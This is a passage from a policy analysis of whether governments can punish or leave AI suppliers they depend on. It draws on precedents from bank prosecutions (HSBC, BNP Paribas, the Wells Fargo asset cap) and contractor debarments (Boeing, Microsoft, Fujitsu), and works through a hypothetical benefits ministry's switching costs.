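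### Slow adoption and available substitutes

Civilian agencies have been slow to adopt AI. They reported more than 1,700 uses in 2024, over twice as many as the year before, but these included many small tools. In an Amazon Web Services survey from late 2024, only 12% of technology managers in the public and nonprofit sectors said their organisation had adopted generative AI. The military's chatbot site suggests that adoption has since grown. Slow adoption can also be risky, because an agency that waits until a crisis may buy the first system it can get without planning how to replace it.

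Governments can choose between several developers. Carollo and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's xAI as the leading ones in the United States. But many of these developers rent computers from Amazon or Microsoft, and Nvidia designs most of the chips. A ministry that switched models might find the new one running in the same company's data centres as the old one. A ministry can probably replace a model's developer more easily than the company that owns the computers.

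Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are another fallback. A ministry that has copied such a model onto its own computers can keep using it even if the developer closes or refuses to serve the government. If the model could take over processing benefit claims in three months, it would reduce L to $0.6 billion, as a second supplier does. As with a copy held in escrow, the ministry would have to test the model first and employ people who can run it.

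Few Americans use open models so far. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of consumers who used AI used an open model, and payment data show a similarly low share among businesses. Use is growing quickly on platforms for technically skilled customers. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so an American or European army might refuse to use them, though a ministry could still use one to translate letters.

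### Banks in 2007 and oil states

The comparison with banks depends on which kind of dependence one measures.

| Measure | AI and large technology companies in the United States | American financial companies in 2007 | Oil states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the economy | Investment of almost 2% of GDP | Output of about 8% of GDP | Oil is often a quarter of GDP or more |
| Share of the main stock index | About a third for seven companies | About a fifth for the whole sector | A poor guide, because states own most of the oil |
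| Government revenue | Less than 9% from the profits of all companies, with more through income tax | Probably less than 5% from profits | About 30% in Norway, and about 60% in Saudi Arabia in 2024 |
| What would stop first | Services that send each case to a model | Payments, wages and loans | Export income, and later public spending |

The first row mixes investment with output, so it gives only a rough idea of scale. The clearest difference is in how much a sudden closure would disrupt. If a large bank had closed without warning in 2007, its customers could not have paid their rent the next day, and frightened lenders would have withdrawn money from other banks. Most users of an AI model today could switch to another or manage without one for a while. By this measure, the United States depended much more on its banks then than it does on AI developers now.

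The technology companies make up a larger share of the stock market than the banks did, and they are becoming somewhat more like banks as they borrow more. Lenders who financed one data centre may refuse to finance the next if a large tenant stops paying. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these risks are becoming more closely connected and harder to observe.

No large country yet receives as much of its revenue from AI companies as Norway does from oil. The nearest parallels are smaller economies, such as Ireland, that depend on a few technology companies. California has many other sources of income tax, but its budget rises and falls with share prices much as an oil state's does with the price of oil.

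### Which governments depend on one company

The American government depends on the AI sector as a whole for growth, savings and tax revenue. Losing one model developer would have little effect on any of these if the others took over its customers and investors stayed calm. The main exception is Nvidia, because it makes up a large share of the stock market and most of the other companies need its chips. California is in a similar position, although it would lose more revenue if share prices fell.

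Dependence on single companies is greater in defence. SpaceX carries out most American launches and owns xAI, so a penalty over xAI's model that was severe enough to threaten the whole company could endanger military satellites. The military may also depend on Anthropic for some classified systems. Microsoft supplies much of the government's office software, which agencies would struggle to replace quickly even if they never used Microsoft's AI.

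Taiwan's economy depends heavily on TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips and accounted for around 40% of the value of Taiwan's main share index at the end of 2025. A Taiwanese regulator would find it very hard to close TSMC, but could still fine it.

Most other governments mainly buy AI services from American companies. They receive little tax from the developers and host fewer of the data centres, so punishing a developer would do less harm to their budgets. It is harder for them to punish a company that is a ministry's only supplier. A small country's benefit system can depend on a company it cannot replace, even if the AI industry makes up very little of the country's GDP.

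## Whether indispensable banks escape punishment

Large banks are the best-documented test of whether a government will punish a company it cannot do without. Evidence published since the 2008 crisis covers both whether lenders expected governments to rescue the banks and what prosecutors did. The evidence is more precise on rescue than on punishment, because lenders price the chance of a rescue every day.

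### What lenders expect

A lender who expects the government to rescue a bank will accept a lower interest rate from it. Economists call this discount an implicit subsidy because the bank saves money even when the government pays nothing. A discount of 15 basis points, or 0.15 percentage points, saves a bank with $1 trillion of debt $1.5 billion a year.

The IMF (2014) compared three ways of estimating the subsidy. The simplest measures the difference between the interest on large banks' bonds and the interest on other banks' bonds. By that measure, large American banks had no advantage for most of the decade to 2013. But they had more debt relative to their capital, and when the IMF compared them only with banks that had borrowed about as heavily, it found an advantage.

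Another method uses the price of insurance against a bank's default. The IMF assumes that shareholders lose everything if a bank defaults, so the share price reflects only the risk of failure. The price of the insurance also reflects the chance that the government will repay the lenders. If the insurance should cost 90 basis points a year based on the share price but actually costs 30, the difference of 60 is the value of the expected rescue. The last method uses credit rating agencies, which publish how much of a bank's rating comes from expected government support.

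| | Discount in 2013 (basis points) | Value to the most important global banks, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 15 | $15–70 billion |
| Japan | 25–60 | $25–110 billion |
| United Kingdom | 20–60 | $20–110 billion |
| Euro area | 60–90 | $90–300 billion |

The ranges are wide, and another official study from the same year casts more doubt on whether American banks still had any advantage. *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014), by GAO, Congress's auditors, used 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013 to compare a bank with $1 trillion in assets and an otherwise similar bank with $10 billion. In all 42, the larger bank borrowed more cheaply in 2008 and 2009. In more than half, it paid more from 2011 to 2013. But the advantage might have returned if the risk of default had been as high as in the crisis. That makes sense, because lenders have little reason to value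 a rescue they do not expect the bank to need.

Reforms after 2008 seem to have reduced the subsidy without ending it. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, studied six of the largest American banks. Before the crisis, market prices implied only about a 5% chance that the government would let such a bank's lenders take losses, according to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025). That chance later rose to between 10% and 20%, but the odds of a rescue still averaged about 87%. Berndt and her colleagues also found that the banks' borrowing from large investors became roughly 170% more expensive, after allowing for their risk of insolvency. Their main results stop before the bank rescues of 2023, which may have raised expectations of a rescue again. Liberty Street Economics' *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020) reports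 that the subsidy fell in Europe and the United States but not in Asia.

More recent European evidence is less encouraging. Deen and Dimitrov (2026), in *Systemic at Home*, start from a formula for the extra interest that lenders charge to cover expected losses:

s = π × p × LGD

Here p is the chance that the bank defaults, LGD is the share of the loan that lenders would then lose, and π is the chance that the government does not rescue them. If p is 2% and LGD is 60%, lenders who expect no rescue charge an extra 1.2%. If π is 0.7, they charge an extra 0.84%. Among 32 large European banks between 2008 and 2024, those with assets above half of their home country's GDP paid an extra charge about 30% smaller than comparable banks did, which corresponds to a π of 0.7, or a 30% chance of rescue. Lenders may expect some help for the comparable banks too, so the true chance could be higher.

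Being on the official list of globally important banks made no measurable difference to the discount lenders gave a bank. Lenders cared about the bank's size relative to its own country, and the discount shrank when the home government's finances looked weaker. Lenders apparently considered both whether the government would need to save the bank and whether it could afford to.

### From Arthur Andersen to deferred prosecution

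Low borrowing costs show that lenders expect a bank to be rescued, but not that it can break the law safely. The American history of punishment begins with an accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest in the world. In March 2002 a federal grand jury indicted it for obstructing an investigation into its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed after hiding its debts. Clients left before the trial. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. In 2005 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the jury instructions were faulty.

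*Prosecuting in the Shadows* (Baker, 2019) puts the loss at some 85,000 jobs. That was about the firm's whole worldwide workforce, and many of its staff moved to rivals along with their clients, so far fewer people ended up out of work. The case still drew fierce criticism of the Justice Department. Prosecutors began to rely on two kinds of agreement that they had hardly used before 2001. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a charge but drop it after a few years if the company pays and reforms. Under a non-prosecution agreement, they do not file a charge at all.

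Andersen's collapse also made the remaining firms harder to punish. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four left, admitted to helping clients evade tax. A conviction might have left large companies a choice of only three auditors, and prosecutors settled for a deferred prosecution agreement and $456 million. A government that closes one of three AI suppliers would have the same difficulty punishing the other two.

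Prosecutors may have generalized too much from the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff looked for public companies that had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none. Andersen was unusual because an auditor's business depends almost entirely on its reputation for honesty, and a convicted auditor needs the regulator's permission to audit public companies.

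### The HSBC settlement

In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through its American subsidiary. It had also processed about $660 million in payments that American sanctions prohibited. HSBC agreed to pay about $1.92 billion and improve its controls under a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors did not charge any of its executives or employees over these offences.

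Internal Treasury emails later showed how officials had discussed the HSBC case. *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, says that the Justice Department's money laundering section had recommended seeking a guilty plea. On 10 September 2012 George Osborne, the British finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve that prosecuting such an important bank could lead to financial contagion. The next day, American and British officials discussed a plea by telephone. If HSBC pleaded guilty, the Comptroller of the Currency would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the bank's American charter, its licence to operate. British regulators warned that even the threat of this "could result in a global financial disaster". In November the attorney general, Eric Holder, joined a meeting at which his department offered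 HSBC a deferred prosecution agreement instead.

This is close to what we would expect on the pessimistic view, but nobody seems to have measured L. When the Justice Department asked the Treasury how a prosecution would affect the financial system, the Treasury replied that it could not offer a meaningful assessment. The most alarming estimates came from Britain, which had its own reasons to protect HSBC. Much of the danger also came from the charter hearing rather than the conviction itself, and the hearing was up to another American agency.

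HSBC got better terms than those in an offer that officials had described as "take-it-or-leave-it". Under the original terms, an executive with a failing compliance score would lose the whole year's bonus. The final terms applied only to senior executives, and a failing score "could" cancel the bonus but no longer had to.

Republican staff wrote the report about a Democratic administration, and the committee did not formally adopt it. The Justice Department refused to hand over its records, so the emails show only what Treasury officials heard about the decision, not how Holder reached it. But Holder's own words support the report's conclusion. In March 2013 he told senators that some banks had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them". In May he told a House committee that people had misconstrued this, and that prosecutors would charge any bank whose guilt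 they could prove beyond a reasonable doubt. HSBC had admitted the facts, so a lack of proof does not explain its treatment. Holder had good reason to correct himself whatever he believed, because an attorney general who calls some banks too large to prosecute weakens every threat against them.

Garrett's *The Rise of Bank Prosecutions* (2016) reports that several years after the agreement, an independent monitor found the bank's controls still far from adequate and identified further "instances of potential financial crimes". Prosecutors still dropped the charges when the five-year agreement ended in December 2017.

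### What the data show

Brandon Garrett, a law professor, has collected records of federal cases against companies since 2001. He found only four convictions of banks between 2001 and 2012. Prosecutors reached 66 deferred or non-prosecution agreements with financial institutions between 2001 and 2014, but they charged individual officers or employees in only 23 of those cases, and the people charged were usually junior. Several banks offended again. UBS made such agreements in 2009, 2011 and 2012, and a subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013.

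Prosecutors were also lenient with other companies, though. Almost half of all deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2012 included no criminal fine, but very few of the agreements with financial institutions lacked one. *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2020) found that prosecutors charged individuals in only 27% of cases with such agreements across all industries between 2001 and 2018, compared with about 35% for financial institutions in the earlier data. If prosecutors spared banks only because banks were indispensable, prosecutors should have treated less essential companies more harshly.

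Bank cases then became much more common. In 2015 eighty banks settled with federal prosecutors, and banks paid almost $7 billion of the $9 billion in corporate criminal penalties. Most of the eighty were Swiss banks in a one-off programme on tax evasion, which brought in less than $1 billion.

Enforcement fell again after the change of president in 2017. Prosecutors took action against 71 financial institutions in the last twenty months of the Obama administration and 17 in the first twenty months of the Trump administration. Total corporate penalties fell from $14.15 billion to $3.4 billion between the same periods. The end of the Swiss programme explains part of the drop. But the economy was no more dependent on its banks in 2018 than in 2016, so dependence cannot explain the rest. Garrett points to softer policies and vacancies in senior posts.

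A direct comparison of banks with other offenders is more troubling. Marvão's *Too big to fine?* describes a study of listed companies, including 25 banks, that the European Commission fined for taking part in cartels. After adjusting for the harm each cartel did, the study found that banks received substantially lower fines than the other companies. Other companies' share prices fell when investigators raided them, while banks' share prices barely moved or rose. Investors may have expected the Commission to treat banks leniently for fear of a crisis. The evidence would be stronger if the harm were easier to compare, but a cartel that manipulates interest rates hurts people very differently from one that fixes the price of lifts.

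### The guilty pleas of 2014

Prosecutors changed their approach with two of Europe's largest banks. In May 2014 Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to helping Americans evade tax and agreed to pay $2.6 billion. Weeks later BNP Paribas, the largest French bank, pleaded guilty to breaking American sanctions and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. President François Hollande had written to President Obama about the case, much as Osborne had written about HSBC, but Obama declined to intervene.

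Neither conviction caused a panic. Prosecutors had consulted the banking regulators beforehand, and both banks kept their licences. New York's regulator also barred BNP for a year from handling certain dollar payments itself, mainly in its oil and gas business, and made it part with employees involved in the offences. These measures punished the part of the bank that had broken the law, and its ordinary customers noticed little. The two pleas suggest that officials had overestimated L in the HSBC case, or at least that they could have reduced it by first settling whether HSBC would keep its charter.

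The guilty pleas left some complaints unresolved. Prosecutors charged no individual at BNP, although they described managers who had approved the offences. Credit Suisse continued to break the law. In May 2025 one of its companies, by then part of UBS, admitted helping clients hide more than $4 billion from the American tax authorities in at least 475 accounts, in breach of the 2014 plea, and agreed to pay about $510 million. Marvão reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission could have barred related UBS businesses from some financial services, but exempted them. A conviction is a weaker deterrent if regulators routinely waive its legal consequences.

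### Growth caps

The Federal Reserve punished Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks, with a limit on growth that it could keep in force for years. The bank's employees had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In February 2018 the Fed barred the bank from exceeding its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its management. Wells Fargo also had to replace four directors, according to a letter from Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee.

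A growth cap works because it reduces the owners' future profits without harming existing customers. Wells Fargo's branches stayed open, and depositors had no reason to rush to withdraw their money. Its shares still fell 9% on the first trading day after the cap was announced, more than twice as much as the market. By early 2025, the assets of JPMorgan Chase, its largest rival, had grown from about $2.5 trillion to more than $4 trillion, while Wells Fargo's had barely grown.

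Wells Fargo's asset cap had no end date. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted it in June 2025, after the bank had met the conditions for removing it and an outside firm had reviewed the work. The bank's shares surged at the news, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025). The Fed ended the rest of the order in March 2026.

L was low but not zero. In April 2020 the Fed relaxed the cap so that Wells Fargo could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. Because the cap was adjustable, the Fed could help those businesses without ending the punishment. The cap also worked slowly. Wells Fargo took seven years to fix its management, and other regulators kept finding new offences in the meantime.

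The Comptroller of the Currency used the same tool on TD Bank, the American arm of a large Canadian bank. In October 2024 TD became the first American bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering. It agreed to pay about $3 billion, and the Comptroller capped the assets of its two American banking subsidiaries at $434 billion. If TD missed its deadlines for reform, the Comptroller could make it shrink by up to 7%. HSBC had avoided a conviction for similar failures twelve years earlier. TD was less important to the world's financial system than HSBC, which may have made it easier to seek a conviction, but prosecutors could also draw on the experience of 2014 and use a penalty that did not threaten depositors.

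A cap could change the outcome of the benefit ministry's dispute with its supplier. When the model trained on medical files was worth $2 billion to the company and it had large reserves, the company could outlast a suspension of its licence. Suppose the regulator instead forbids it to take new customers until it deletes the model. The company forgoes $100 million a month in profit, and the ministry loses $10 million a month because it cannot extend the system to other benefits. The government could maintain the cap for 100 months before its losses exceeded B, which is $1 billion. After 20 months, the company would have lost more than the model is worth, so it should give way first.

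If the regulator capped the company's total computing power instead of its new contracts, the company might drop the ministry to make room for customers who pay more. A ban on releasing new models would put pressure on the company sooner, because AI models lose their value within months.

A cap is also more dangerous for a company that depends on investors' money. Wells Fargo earned billions of dollars a year under its cap. Suppose the benefit supplier loses $150 million a month and has $1.5 billion in reserves. If investors stopped funding it when the cap took effect, its money would run out in ten months. The ministry needs nine months to replace the supplier, so it would have to start within a month.

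### From banks to AI companies

Banks are unusually vulnerable to panic. A bank owes its depositors cash on demand but has lent most of it out for years, so a rumour can ruin it within days, and lenders to similar banks may panic too. This is why British regulators feared even the threat of a charter hearing. An AI company has no depositors, and the benefit ministry could not leave its AI supplier within a week of an indictment even if it wanted to. Prosecutors should therefore find it easier to charge an AI company than a bank, unless the company depends on lenders who could refuse to renew its loans.

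Banks can also be slow to replace, and the IMF lists a lack of substitutes among the reasons a bank may be too important to fail, along with its size, complexity and connections with other banks. Losing an AI supplier does harm more slowly than a bank run, so officials have more time to prepare, but the harm is harder to repair. A central bank can stop a run by lending over a weekend, but no authority can give a ministry a replacement claims system unless somebody has already built and tested one.

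Governments are also much more important customers to AI companies than they were to HSBC. The officials who pleaded for HSBC worried about the wider economy, but a minister for social affairs would plead for an AI supplier to protect the ministry's own service. The minister would know in detail what would break and would have a good reason to exaggerate it. On the other hand, the ministry can deduct a fine from what it pays its supplier, which the Justice Department could not do with HSBC.

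Bank regulators also already had examiners inside Wells Fargo, who could see whether it was obeying the cap and improving its management. AI regulators mostly lack this access. A regulator that told an AI company to delete a model or take no new customers would need similar access to its computers and contracts, preferably before any offence. Otherwise it would have to rely on the company's own account when deciding whether to end the penalty.

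## Whether governments can punish or leave indispensable contractors

Government contractors resemble AI suppliers more closely than banks do, because the government is both their customer and their regulator. A government that catches a contractor breaking the law can refuse to give it more work, an option prosecutors did not have with HSBC. But refusing also hurts the government unless someone else can do the work, and customers often find it harder to switch suppliers the longer they stay with one.

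### How lock-in forms

Switching costs are the money and time a customer needs to replace one supplier with another. In government IT, they usually build up through ordinary decisions. For example, a ministry keeps ten years of records in a format that only one company's software reads properly. Its staff learn that company's programs and write thousands of small spreadsheet tools that don't work in any others. Security officials spend months, sometimes more than a year, checking the company's cloud service before it may hold sensitive data, and a rival's service would have to pass the same checks. The company sells email, storage and security software in one bundle, so dropping one part saves little.

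Cloud companies have charged customers for moving their data out, although an EU law will ban switching charges from 12 January 2027. The British competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers changed provider in a year.

AI adds a less visible kind of lock-in, because staff adapt their work to a particular model. Suppose a benefits ministry has written long instructions for its supplier's model and built checks for the model's usual mistakes. The model misreads 2% of a million claims a month, and a rival model misreads the same share but different claims. If it switched to the rival, 20,000 households a month could suffer errors that the ministry's checks were not designed to catch.

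The nine months that the ministry needs to replace its supplier, and the three it needs with a second supplier ready, might break down like this:

| Step | No preparation | Second supplier ready |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a supplier and sign a contract | 2 months | Already done |
| Approve its security | 3 months | Already done |
| Connect the software and move the data | 1 month | ½ month |
| Adapt the instructions and test them on old claims | 2 months | 1½ months |
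| Hand over the claims in stages | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total | 9 months | 3 months |

Buying rules and security checks take up five of the nine months, and the ministry could finish both before anything went wrong.

### Suspension and debarment in the United States

American agencies can exclude a contractor by suspending it during an investigation or court case, or by debarring it for a fixed period, generally up to three years. Suspension requires adequate evidence of an offence such as fraud or bribery. Debarment requires a conviction, a civil judgment or proof that the offence more likely than not took place. One agency's decision binds all the others.

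The official deciding whether to exclude a company must judge its "present responsibility", meaning whether the government can trust it now. The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* explains that officials may exclude a company under the general purchasing rules only to protect the government, not to punish the company. A company that has dismissed the people responsible, repaid the money and improved its controls can therefore keep its eligibility after a serious offence. Agencies often settle such cases with an administrative agreement, in which the company accepts outside auditors or other conditions. This approach is sensible for a buyer but a weak deterrent, because companies have less reason to obey the law if they can stay eligible by reforming after an offence.

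Several other rules limit the harm to an agency when it excludes a contractor. Existing contracts normally continue, and an exclusion can cover a single division of a company. The head of an agency can waive an exclusion for a "compelling reason". At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to *2009.405 Effect of listing*, such a reason exists when refusing the contract would seriously harm the agency's programmes and stop it from carrying out its mission. POGO, a group that monitors government spending, says waivers typically require that nobody else can supply the product or that national security is at stake. Waivers make it easier to exclude an indispensable firm, because the agency can still buy the few things it cannot get elsewhere. However, the contracts for those things are often the firm's most valuable.

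Continuing to buy from an offender can also weaken the legal case for excluding it later. In 2001 a federal court overturned the Agriculture Department's suspension of Lion Raisins for falsifying certificates. The department had known the facts for well over a year, and in that time it had declared the company a responsible contractor five times and awarded it five contracts. Some later courts have declined to apply the ruling. Where courts follow it, an agency that keeps renewing a supplier's contract while it looks for a replacement could lose the right to exclude the supplier once it finds one.

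### Who gets excluded

Official figures do not show whether large contractors escape punishment. The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee counted 423 suspensions, 1,165 proposed debarments and 1,009 debarments in the 2023 fiscal year, but it did not separate companies by size, and one offender can appear in all three totals.

Robbins (2016), in *A Deep Dive Into FY 2016 Suspension, Debarment Stats*, looked up excluded companies in business databases and found that small firms made up at least 90% of the American companies of known size that the Defense Department excluded, and 84% of those the General Services Administration excluded. Robbins and Nguyen (2025), in *Suspension And Debarment*, say agencies still exclude small firms far more often than large ones, and call the overall level of activity in the agencies they follow "shockingly low".

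The great majority of American companies are small, so these percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. A fairer comparison would be between large and small companies that committed similar offences. The closest evidence is in *Suspension and debarment*, an article by Amey from about 2005. It reports that the ten largest federal contractors had 280 cases of proven or alleged misconduct between 1990 and 2003 and paid more than $2.97 billion in fines, settlements and related costs. Yet none of the 43,000 people and businesses then on the exclusion list was a large contractor.

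Warnock (2021), in *Principled or Practical Responsibility*, points out that companies with thousands of employees and ambitious contracts seldom have clean records, so some leniency may be reasonable. But Warnock also reports that agencies often debar smaller contractors, while they exclude large ones only briefly and often waive the exclusion. *FCPA Sanctions*, a law review article on foreign bribery, blames the government's dependence on them and calls the problem "too big to debar". Robbins has a more innocent explanation, that large companies can afford to show debarring officials their reforms before a case begins.

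The Trump administration has excluded contractors more readily, but its largest actions have hit small firms. In January 2026 the Small Business Administration suspended more than 1,000 companies from a contracting programme for disadvantaged businesses (McAdams, Elling and colleagues, *Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension and Debarment in Federal Contracting*, 2026).

### Boeing's rockets

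The American government suspended part of an indispensable firm in 2003. At the time, the Air Force relied on two companies, Boeing and Lockheed Martin, to launch its large satellites. Investigators found that Boeing had held thousands of pages of Lockheed's confidential documents when the two competed for launches in 1998. On 24 July the Air Force suspended three Boeing units and three former employees. It also cut Boeing's launches under the 1998 contract from 19 to 12, raised Lockheed's from 7 to 14 and disqualified Boeing from three more launches, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF announces Boeing inquiry results* (2003). Universe Today put Boeing's loss at $1 billion.

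Lockheed could not immediately replace Boeing everywhere because it still had to upgrade a West Coast launch pad, at an estimated cost of $200 million. Ten weeks into the suspension, the Air Force used a waiver to buy a Boeing rocket for a spy satellite. Boeing was the only company that could carry out the mission, according to U.S. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific's *AIR FORCE AWARDS FINAL EELV BUY II* (2003). In December, Lockheed won another launch without competition because Boeing was ineligible, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Officials announce EELV contract award* (2003).

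Amey counts three waivers, worth more than $100 million in total. They returned only a small part of what Boeing had lost. Spaceflight Now's *Pentagon strips 7 launches from Boeing Delta 4 rocket* had reported that the suspension might end within months, but it lasted until 4 March 2005. Jablonski's *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension* reports that, at 20 months, it was the longest any major defence contractor had served. Boeing had to accept an outside compliance officer, and the Air Force could suspend it again if prosecutors brought charges.

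The Air Force's dependence on Boeing probably influenced when it ended the suspension. It was preparing to award another 18 to 24 launches, and without Boeing it would have had one bidder. FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted* quotes Peter Teets, the acting Air Force secretary, calling two proven launch systems "imperative". The Air Force was still able to punish a company it needed because Lockheed could take over most of the launches and the waivers covered the missions that Lockheed could not.

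The telephone company MCI, formerly WorldCom, got easier treatment. The General Services Administration lifted MCI's suspension on 7 January 2004, three days before a long-distance contract was due to expire, although Amey notes that federal investigations were still under way.

### The 737 MAX prosecution

Prosecutors faced a harder choice with Boeing's airliner business. 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. American regulators grounded the model for 20 months, which cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. In January 2021 the company admitted that employees had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the aircraft's flight-control software. It signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement worth $2.5 billion, of which most was compensation for airlines and $243.6 million was a criminal fine.

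On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and in July the company agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the plea deal in December, partly because of how the independent monitor would be chosen. In May 2025 the department settled for a non-prosecution agreement. Boeing promised to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion and to hire a compliance consultant, but avoided a conviction and a monitor. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, writing that he disagreed with the deal but lacked the power to block it.

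Boeing is one of only two companies that make most of the world's large airliners, and more than a third of its revenue comes from the American government. In March 2025, three months before the trial was due to start, President Trump announced that Boeing would build the F-47 fighter under a contract worth more than $20 billion. But Boeing was just as important in July 2024, when prosecutors insisted on a guilty plea, so its importance may not fully explain their later forbearance. By May 2025, the administration had changed and the judge had rejected the first deal. A conviction would not necessarily have stopped the fighter programme, since debarment is optional and the Pentagon could have granted a waiver.

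The FAA penalized Boeing without needing a conviction. It grounded the 737 MAX, which took Boeing's best-selling product off the market, and airlines managed with other planes. After the panel blew out, the agency limited production of the plane to 38 a month, much as the Federal Reserve had capped Wells Fargo. The limit hurt Boeing less than it might have because the company built fewer than 38 a month for most of the following year. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

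### Microsoft after the 2023 intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read government email. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone and broke into the account of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, reported in April 2024 that a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft had allowed the intrusion and that the company's security culture needed an overhaul. At the time of the report, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

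No American agency fined Microsoft over the intrusion or suspended it from contracts. The following month, two senators objected to a Pentagon plan to move its offices to a more expensive Microsoft licence with additional security features. In September 2025 the General Services Administration signed a government-wide discount agreement with Microsoft and expected the deal to save about $3 billion in the first year. Some agencies also received Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, free for up to 12 months.

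Microsoft's weak security may have helped it sell more. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid extra for detailed activity logs. This gave other agencies a reason to buy the logs too, until Microsoft agreed to include more logging in cheaper licences. After an earlier hacking campaign, the company had offered agencies free security upgrades for a limited period. Former employees told ProPublica that Microsoft expected agencies to pay for the upgrades once the free period ended, because replacing them would be too much trouble.

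The case is an imperfect test of punishment, because the board found poor security rather than a crime. But American rules also allow debarment for any other cause serious enough to affect a contractor's present responsibility, so agencies could at least have opened a review. In response to the criticism, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus. He received about half of what he would otherwise have got, though his total pay rose to $79 million. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

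### Fujitsu and the British debarment list

Fujitsu supplied Horizon, the accounting system that the British Post Office introduced in 1999. Horizon reported shortfalls that did not exist, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them for theft or false accounting. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained serious faults. After a television drama about the scandal aired in January 2024, Fujitsu admitted a moral obligation to contribute to compensation. It also promised not to bid for new public contracts until a public inquiry had finished, except where it already worked for the customer or the government needed its skills.

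Those exceptions covered much of Fujitsu's government business. It had worked on systems for tax collection, police records and flood warnings, and the tax authority was among the bodies that extended its contracts. By the end of 2025 the government had paid victims more than £1 billion, and Fujitsu had contributed nothing.

The Post Office itself could not leave Fujitsu, despite having strong reasons to do so and more than five years to prepare. It tried to build a replacement for Horizon, but the estimated cost rose from £180 million to about £1.1 billion, and in 2025 it was still paying Fujitsu to run the old system.

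Britain has since created a central debarment list. The system took effect on 24 February 2025, according to the official guidance page *Debarment Review Service (DRS)*. Investigators recommend whether to list a supplier, and a minister decides. Public bodies must then refuse suppliers listed on the most serious grounds, with limited exceptions, and may choose whether to refuse those listed on other grounds.

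Exceptions again protect the buyer, since public bodies can award a contract directly to an excluded supplier if there is an "overriding public interest", according to the guidance *Direct award*. This includes contracts needed to keep critical national infrastructure running, or to keep a sector running if the country's defence, security or economic stability relies on it. A contract with a large AI supplier might well qualify.

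Nobody has yet tested the system against an important company. The Ministry of Defence (2026) confirmed in August that the list was still empty, so companies have little reason to fear it. However, the law is new, and many of its grounds expire after five years, which makes it poorly suited to a scandal as old as Horizon.

### Public bodies that left Microsoft

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is replacing Microsoft's office software with open-source programs, which anyone may use and modify. It decided in April 2024 to move about 30,000 computers. Over about six months, ending in October 2025, it transferred more than 40,000 mailboxes containing over 100 million emails and calendar entries. The state expected to save more than €15 million a year in licence fees, against a one-off cost of €9 million in 2026.

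During the move, judges and other staff complained about delayed or missing email, and the minister in charge apologised. Late in 2025, about a fifth of workplaces outside the tax administration still used Microsoft's programs, mainly because some specialised government software worked only with Word or Excel.

Denmark's digital ministry announced in June 2025 that its staff would stop using Microsoft Office within months but keep Windows. The minister said they could return to Office temporarily if the change proved too complicated. The ministry is small, so its experience will not show much about what a tax authority or an army would face. The Danish city of Aarhus moved some of its cloud services to a German company and reportedly cut their annual cost from 800,000 kroner to 225,000.

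Munich had earlier moved about 15,000 computers from Windows to the open-source system Linux over roughly a decade, but the city voted in 2017 to return to Windows at a cost of around €50 million. Staff had complained about incompatible documents, and the city had organised its computer support badly. Critics pointed out that Microsoft had just moved its German headquarters to Munich. The move would fit the argument about jobs and tax revenue, but nobody has shown that it decided the vote.

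None of these governments was punishing Microsoft for an offence, and all could choose their own timetable. Even the fastest large change, Schleswig-Holstein's email migration, took longer than the five months the benefit ministry would have for replacing its supplier. A government that starts replacing a supplier only after an offence will therefore usually not finish in time.

### Whether AI makes switching easier

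In one respect, AI models are easier to replace than office software. Many suppliers accept requests in nearly the same format, so a programmer can sometimes switch a system to another model by changing one line of code. AI can also reduce older forms of lock-in, because it can read code that nobody at a ministry understands, translate it into a modern programming language and write tests to compare the old and new systems. This could save a great deal of money, since the American government spends around 80% of its technology budget on running and maintaining existing systems.

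Finding out whether the replacement works is the slow part. Old benefit software may contain thousands of undocumented exceptions, some required by law and others mistakes. AI can list them, but an official has to decide which to keep.

Suppose AI halves the time needed to connect a new supplier's software and to adapt and test the instructions, from three months to one and a half. The unprepared ministry would then need seven and a half months instead of nine. L would fall from $1.8 billion to $1.5 billion but remain above B, so the threat to close the supplier would still not be credible. If the ministry had also approved a rival's security in advance, it would need only four and a half months, L would be $0.9 billion, and the threat would be credible.

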